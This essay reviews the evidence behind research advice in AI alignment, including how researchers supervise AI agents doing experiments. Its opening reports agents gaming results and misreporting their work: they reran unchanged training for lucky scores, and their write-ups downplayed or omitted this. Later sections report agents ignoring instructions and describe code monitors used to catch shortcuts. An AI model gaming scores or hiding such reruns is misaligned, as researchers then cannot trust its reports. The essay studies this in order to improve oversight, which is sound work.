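Researchers can't rely on an agent's report to reveal that something went wrong. Both models in Epoch's original test repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5's working notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, the agent had rerun an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance.

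Trying ten variants and reporting the best is an old problem, but when an agent runs the experiments, the researcher may not know there were ten. An automatic log of every run would let the researcher count them. The researcher can also rerun the winning method once with new seeds, which takes little of their time.

The 2026 post describes a way to understand a complicated experiment. The researcher asks the agent for a single file that reproduces the main result, reads it from top to bottom, runs it, and checks whether the effect appears again in the same direction. Doing this full check only when other work depends on a result saves a lot of time. If a quick check takes 15 minutes and a full one takes two hours, fully checking all 20 experiments in a week would take 40 hours. Quickly checking all 20 and fully checking only the three that turn out to matter would take 11.

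The weakness of this rule is that people rarely build on negative results. If a bug makes a good idea fail, the researcher may drop the idea and never look at the code again. A result that is about to end a line of work therefore deserves a full check too.

Nanda's stricter advice, from September 2025, is that newcomers should use language models heavily for coding but reimplement key experiments by hand. Nanda is willing to use the tools, and credits Gemini 2.5 Pro as a co-author of the guide to the research process. Rewriting code by hand provides a check that is independent of the agent. Suppose 10% of experiments contain a serious error, and half of those errors are misunderstandings that the agent would repeat. Even if the agent's single-file version exposes all the others, 5% of experiments will still be wrong unless the researcher notices the mistake while reading. If rewriting by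 hand catches nine errors in ten, that falls to 1%. The improvement may be worth a day's work for the central result of a paper, but not for 20 exploratory ones.

Other models can do some of the checking. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training, and couldn't change the description after seeing the results. One monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another rejected any method whose code differed materially from the description. Nanda suggests that researchers who want criticism of their written work tell the model somebody else wrote it, because models tend to flatter the user.

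### When reviewing is the slow step

The 2026 post describes reviewing as the biggest drain on its author's time. Suppose each experiment takes a researcher 15 minutes to brief, an hour to review and half an hour to think about, while the agent works for four hours. The researcher can handle about 4.6 experiments in an eight-hour day, and two or three agents are enough to run them. Another agent would only produce more unread reports, but cutting the review to half an hour would raise the total to 6.4 experiments. The author shortens reviews by telling the agent that they will be the reader, so it can leave out background they already know. They run several agents at once, but find constant switching tiring and don't try to keep every agent busy.

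Surveys of scientists suggest that AI is moving delays to later stages of research in other fields too. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to have output checked. Such estimates may be unreliable, since software developers in a METR trial misjudged whether AI had sped them up. In alignment research, the backlog is more likely to consist of results nobody has read, because an agent can often test a hypothesis the same day, while a biologist may have to wait for a laboratory.

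Scientists seem to question only some of what ChatGPT gives them. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that the 1,819 academic scientists it studied asked ChatGPT for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise.

All this weakens the case for giving implementation speed 45% of the weight, as Perez did in 2024, when writing code was the slow step. Designing a small experiment and describing it clearly still save time, but programming quickly matters less. Kapoor and Narayanan point to Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the overall gain. Suppose coding takes up 60% of a project. Making it ten times faster cuts the project to 46% of its original length, and making it 100 times faster cuts it only to about 41%. If reviewing the agents' work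 adds back 10% of the original time, the project takes about 51% even with coding 100 times faster.

Steinhardt's rule for ordering tasks still works if the researcher counts only their own hours. In the earlier alignment example, suppose agents reduce the researcher's share to one hour for the dataset, half an hour for checking the behaviour and an hour and a half for the fix. The best order is still to check the behaviour, then work on the fix, then build the dataset, but building the dataset first wastes about 35 minutes on average instead of ten and a half hours. Careful ordering is then hardly worth the effort unless the computing is expensive.

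Perez's order of methods also becomes less strict, because an agent can prepare a fine-tuning run while the researcher tries prompts. Talking to the model first is still a good idea, because researchers often discover from its replies that they were asking the wrong question. An agent that goes straight to fine-tuning may answer that wrong question before anyone notices the mistake.

### Putting the guides into an agent's instructions

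Researchers now also put research advice into the standing instructions that agents read. The 2026 post describes a shorthand for a whole procedure, in which the agent makes a separate copy of the code, lists its tasks before starting, runs the experiment with the standard tool and presents the results on an easily browsed page. An agent also periodically reads past transcripts to see what went badly, and the lessons go into the tools and instructions for later projects.

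Nobody appears to have measured whether adding one of the guides improves an agent's research. The nearest evidence isn't encouraging. After pilot runs in which agents explored too little, Kirgis and colleagues told them to wait 48 hours before writing unless a second agent judged the exploration sufficient. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early on and then ignored them. Both also exceeded the page limit, and one never used the best reviewing tool available. Kirgis and colleagues think the instructions faded as the agents condensed their long histories to fit the model's limited working memory. They had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the instructions after the pilots, but it made sweeping changes based on single runs, with little benefit.

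Chen and colleagues tested a different kind of guidance by starting 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and letting the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups performed about equally well. With groups this small, though, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.7 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the human ideas.

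Software can enforce some advice. Chen and colleagues' evaluator scored a method only if its code had passed the monitor, and any edited code had to pass again. A researcher could also withhold the final test data from the agent until the method is settled. It is much harder to write a program that detects when an agent has explored enough.

That also makes the guides' effect on agents hard to measure. Detecting a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 runs with a guide and 175 without. This is feasible when a program can score the runs, but such tasks leave little need for advice about when to stop exploring or which objection is fatal. That advice should matter most on open-ended questions, where an expert needs days to review each result, and Kirgis and colleagues managed only two papers.

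## What evidence is there that the advice works?

Nobody appears to have tested a guide by giving it to some researchers and not others. The guides' writers mostly offer their own experience as evidence. The closest experiments either involve people in other jobs or test a single assumption behind the advice.

### What the authors' experience shows

Steinhardt gives the clearest before-and-after comparison. He reports making little progress for over a year, then completing a project every four months, though he says other changes also contributed to the improvement. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, he expects his ideas to at least double the productivity of readers who don't already work in a similar way.

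A researcher who adopts a new method would probably have improved somewhat anyway, because researchers get better with practice. People also tend to change their methods after a bad spell, and bad spells are partly luck. Suppose a researcher finishes three projects a year on average, at random times, and never gets better or worse. The chance of finishing nothing in a given year is e^−3, or 5%. If the researcher adopts a new method after such a year, their output will probably jump from zero to about three projects a year, even if the method is useless. Luck isn't the most likely explanation for any one person's improvement, but among a few hundred researchers, quite a few would improve like this by luck alone.

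Nanda and Perez have watched more people. Nanda cites over 20 papers he has supervised, and Perez describes what his strong collaborators do, which he can compare with the habits of weaker ones. But a collaborator who gets results quickly may just be a better programmer, in which case telling a slower one to run smaller experiments might not help much. Supervisors also tend to give all their students similar advice, so they rarely see how those students would have done without it.

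A bigger problem is that researchers who followed the same habits and failed wrote no guides. Suppose 80 out of 100 successful researchers test the riskiest part of a project first. If 80 out of 100 unsuccessful ones do too, the habit is unrelated to success. If only 40 do, then 67% of the people with the habit succeeded, compared with 25% of those without it. The guides can only help us estimate the share of successful researchers who have the habit.

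Testimony is more useful for learning how research goes wrong. Steinhardt, for example, says he spent months on approaches that all failed for the same reason, and readers can check whether they are making the same mistake.

One AI safety researcher tried to get beyond a single person's experience by interviewing people who had done good research. The researcher held structured interviews with Nanda, Lauro Langosco (who works on models that learn the wrong goal) and one other person, and talked informally with several more. The interviewer wanted to know what mistakes a bright, technical newcomer would neither notice nor be able to fix quickly, and concluded that they concerned research taste, suspicion of one's own results, and communication. Taste seemed to explain most of the gap between junior and senior researchers, while many people apparently learned to be suspicious enough of their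 results from a single round of peer review.

Fast iteration appears only among the minor points, although Perez gives implementation speed 45% of the weight. The interview question may explain this, since newcomers can usually tell when they are slow at coding. Like the guides, the interviews draw only on people who had succeeded. They also aren't independent of the guides, since Nanda was one of the three formal interviewees and the write-up recommends Steinhardt's essay.

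### What training programmes have measured

A training programme could fill this gap, because its participants include people who don't succeed. But the most relevant analysis from MATS, *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, is about admissions. It covers the summer 2026 cohort, which had about 2,200 applicants. In the final stage, 393 of them took a test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted. They ranked 47% of those rated "exceeds expectations" on the test and 12% of those rated "below expectations". In a random pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked applicant had the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

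The link is modest, and it is with mentors' opinions rather than research results. The mentors also seem to have known the scores, since according to the analysis they "looked past" high scores when there was evidence that an applicant had misused AI. So the link may partly come from mentors relying on the test.

Test scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with a combined rating of research, technical and soft skills, which fits the idea that taste is a separate ability. But MATS had already used that rating to decide who reached the final stage, and such selection can hide a correlation. The analysis doesn't cover how the fellows later worked, so it can't show whether any habit led to better research.

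### Trials with company founders

The best controlled evidence comes from business. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020) describes a trial that followed 116 Italian start-ups for about a year. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (2024), by Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, combines that trial with three others in Milan, Turin and London, for a total of 759 firms.

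In each trial, the researchers randomly assigned firms to one of two courses. Both courses had the same number of sessions and taught the same tools, such as customer interviews and surveys, and each instructor taught both. In the treatment group, founders also had to explain why their business should work, derive hypotheses from that explanation, and use the tools to test them. The control group could use the tools however they liked.

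One founder in the treatment group, who sold consumer electronics, believed that most customers don't understand technology and only want a problem solved. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and others simply as products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better.

| Outcome | Effect of the scientific training | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped the project | 9.8 percentage points more often | 0.001 |
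| Time of dropping it | 2.7 weeks earlier | 0.009 |
| Made exactly one radical change | 8.3 points more often | 0.003 |
| Made more than two radical changes | 3.7 points less often | 0.001 |
| Revenue | About €7,000 more | 0.03 |

(A radical change means a major change to what the firm offered or to whom.)

The effect on dropping projects is the most convincing result, because it was positive in all four trials. It doesn't show that the founders dropped the right projects, since nobody knows how those businesses would have done. The revenue result could help answer that, but it is sensitive to outliers. Many firms earned nothing, while one earned almost €1.5 million, which alone shifted its group's average by about €3,900.

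The first trial also found that trained founders made more radical changes overall, but the later trials didn't confirm this. FORRT, an open-science project with an atlas of replications, lists the 2024 study as a successful replication, which is true of the findings overall but not of that result. The 2024 study also isn't fully independent of the first trial, because Camuffo led both and its sample includes the firms from the first trial.

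Like researchers, founders work on uncertain ideas, most of which fail, and have to decide whether to continue, change direction or stop. But many founders had probably never been taught to test a hypothesis, whereas most researchers have, so the same course would probably change researchers less. A founder can also measure success in sales within months, while the value of a research direction may take years to become clear. The trials are relevant to the advice about hypotheses and about stopping, but provide little evidence on working fast or the order of tasks.

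Someone could run the same kind of trial on researchers, but it would need around 750 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the effect on dropping projects. That is more than six MATS cohorts of about 120 fellows each.

*Exploit or Explore?* provides some evidence about scientists themselves, though not from a trial. It uses data on scientific labs to simulate what would have happened if they hadn't explored new ideas, and estimates that they would have produced substantially less work and fewer citations. This supports spending time on exploration, if the model behind the simulation is right.

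### Why self-reported speed is unreliable

Several guides estimate how much a habit speeds up research. Steinhardt estimates a doubling, and Perez estimates a tenfold gain from looking for the quickest check. A METR trial gives a reason to be wary of such estimates.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

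The developers could estimate time reasonably well in general, and their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time they later recorded. Their mistake was in comparing two ways of working, which they never got to try on the same task. So the trial is a reason to doubt anyone's estimate of how much a method has sped them up, but not Steinhardt's claim that he can estimate how long a task will take. Some developers said that AI made the work take less effort, which people could easily mistake for speed. A day of making quick plots may feel productive for similar reasons. Steinhardt's count of finished projects is better evidence because it's harder to misjudge.

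The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Among the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). Among the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. Some worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the data suggest that newer models speed developers up, but that this kind of trial is now unreliable.

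A trial of research habits could run into the same problem, because someone who believes in quick experiments won't want half their projects randomly assigned to start with a month of preparation.

### Can researchers tell which ideas will work?

Much of the advice on choosing projects assumes that experienced people can recognise a good idea before anyone has tried it. Researchers have tested this assumption more directly than they have tested any of the working habits.

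*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 experts in natural language processing could tell which of two ideas from published papers had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), which is no better than guessing. With so few pairs, the true rate could be from about 34% to 63%.

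Two other figures from this study are less impressive than they look. The best expert on each topic did better, with 60% overall, but Wen and colleagues picked these experts using the same answers. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the best of them would get 69% right on average. The experts also agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but this is only slightly more than the 69% expected from five people flipping coins, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

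The results were partly predictable, though. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding relevant papers. The model was right on 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs and on 77% of the full set of 1,585. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models, with 11,488 pairs. This approach fits Nanda's view that taste comes from seeing many examples. A researcher doing three projects a year would need 2,000 years to see 6,000 outcomes first-hand, so most examples have to come from other people's work.

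The experts may be better at judging ideas than this test suggests. Every pair came from published papers, so somebody had already thought each idea worth carrying out. Rejecting hopeless ideas may be easier than choosing between two reasonable ones.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether reviewers' judgements of research ideas held up once the projects were done. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or a language model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and then wrote a short paper. Before this work, reviewers had scored the AI's ideas at 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas at 4.8. Afterwards, reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from gave the AI's projects 4.1 and the human ones 4.8, a difference small enough to be chance.

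Scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases, partly because the scores were noisy. If half the variation in each set were random, even a perfect link would appear as a correlation of 0.5. The study also didn't allow participants to change the core method, whereas the guides tell researchers to adapt an idea as they learn. It therefore tested how well reviewers could judge the first version of an idea, and a good researcher might have made some of the failed ideas work by changing them.

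The experts in both studies judged ideas in natural language processing. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety to score 135 AI-written research proposals in that field. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs. Before the discussions, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time.

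Discussion alone didn't improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was higher, at 68%, only for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept mainly pairs with such judgements and a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimate that researchers agree 77% of the time on the resulting 92 pairs. So researchers can agree about clear cases, but most of the proposals weren't clear.

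Some of the disagreement was easy to fix, because someone had misread the proposal (17% of cases) or didn't know about relevant earlier work (9%). More often, the researchers had different expectations about what would happen, such as whether a technique would generalise (23%), or gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility (21%). An experiment could settle disagreements about what would happen, but not about how to weigh these criteria.

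Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the researchers were right, because nobody carried out the proposals. Ten people who have read the same papers could all overrate the same popular technique, for example. The advice to practise by predicting a mentor's opinion has the same limitation.

### Taste within a single project

Choosing the next experiment may be easier to judge than choosing the project, because the result arrives sooner. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill by the experiments' results rather than by other people's opinions of them. In the study, 24 human experts and 20 AI models chose experiments on eight machine learning tasks. A separate AI agent wrote all the code, so programming speed hardly mattered. Each run had up to 40 hours on one graphics processor to get the best score it could. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing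 time of the best expert attempt on each task to reach the same score.

In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people behind the strongest human runs began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Human experts also usually changed only one thing per experiment. This is the closest anyone has come to linking habits like those in the guides to results in the same field, but it's only an observation about people who did well. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, yet its estimated efficiency was 1.68 times that of the best expert attempts, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 3.81. The tasks had deliberately low-noise scoring, which would make repeating runs less useful than it is in most alignment work.

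Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking between experiments. It often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early, as several of the guides recommend. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the plausible range was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no benefit. Any gain could also have come from the extra thinking or from its much wider literature search, rather than from the practices the guides recommend.

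In a further test, models predicted the score of the next experiment from the earlier results in the same run. Their accuracy was halfway between that of assuming the score wouldn't change and the best that random variation would allow. This suggests that small decisions within a project are more predictable than whole directions, although predicting the next score is a different task from comparing two published ideas.

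### Which recommendations have the most support?

| Recommendation | Main support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a surprising result on new data | Statistical argument; replication studies in psychology | A measure of how much it helps in alignment |
| Compare with a strong baseline | Direct tests in the field, such as those of sparse autoencoders | How often a weak baseline misleads people |
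| State a hypothesis and try to refute it | Founder trials by Camuffo and colleagues | A trial with researchers |
| Drop weak projects sooner, without constantly changing direction | The same trials; conflicting testimony from Schulman and Nanda | Evidence that people drop the right projects |
| Do the part with the highest chance of failure per hour first | Mathematical argument; Steinhardt's testimony | Evidence that researchers estimate the chances well enough |
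| Keep experiments small and quick | Argument; testimony from several authors | Any comparison with slower work |
| Learn taste by predicting a mentor's opinion | Testimony from Nanda | Evidence that mentors' opinions predict results |
| Follow a particular number, such as Nanda's two-hour limit | One author's experience | Any test of the number |

The first two recommendations have the strongest support because they concern whether a result is true, which statistics and repeated experiments can settle. Advice about how to spend a working day is much harder to test, so the emphasis on speed is supported mostly by argument and testimony.

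The studies of prediction give some indirect support for working quickly. If experts can barely tell which of two plausible ideas will work, they will probably achieve more by spending an afternoon trying both than debating them. This only applies when trials are quick. When each idea would take 100 hours to test, as in the study by Si and colleagues, researchers still have to choose, even if their judgement is poor.
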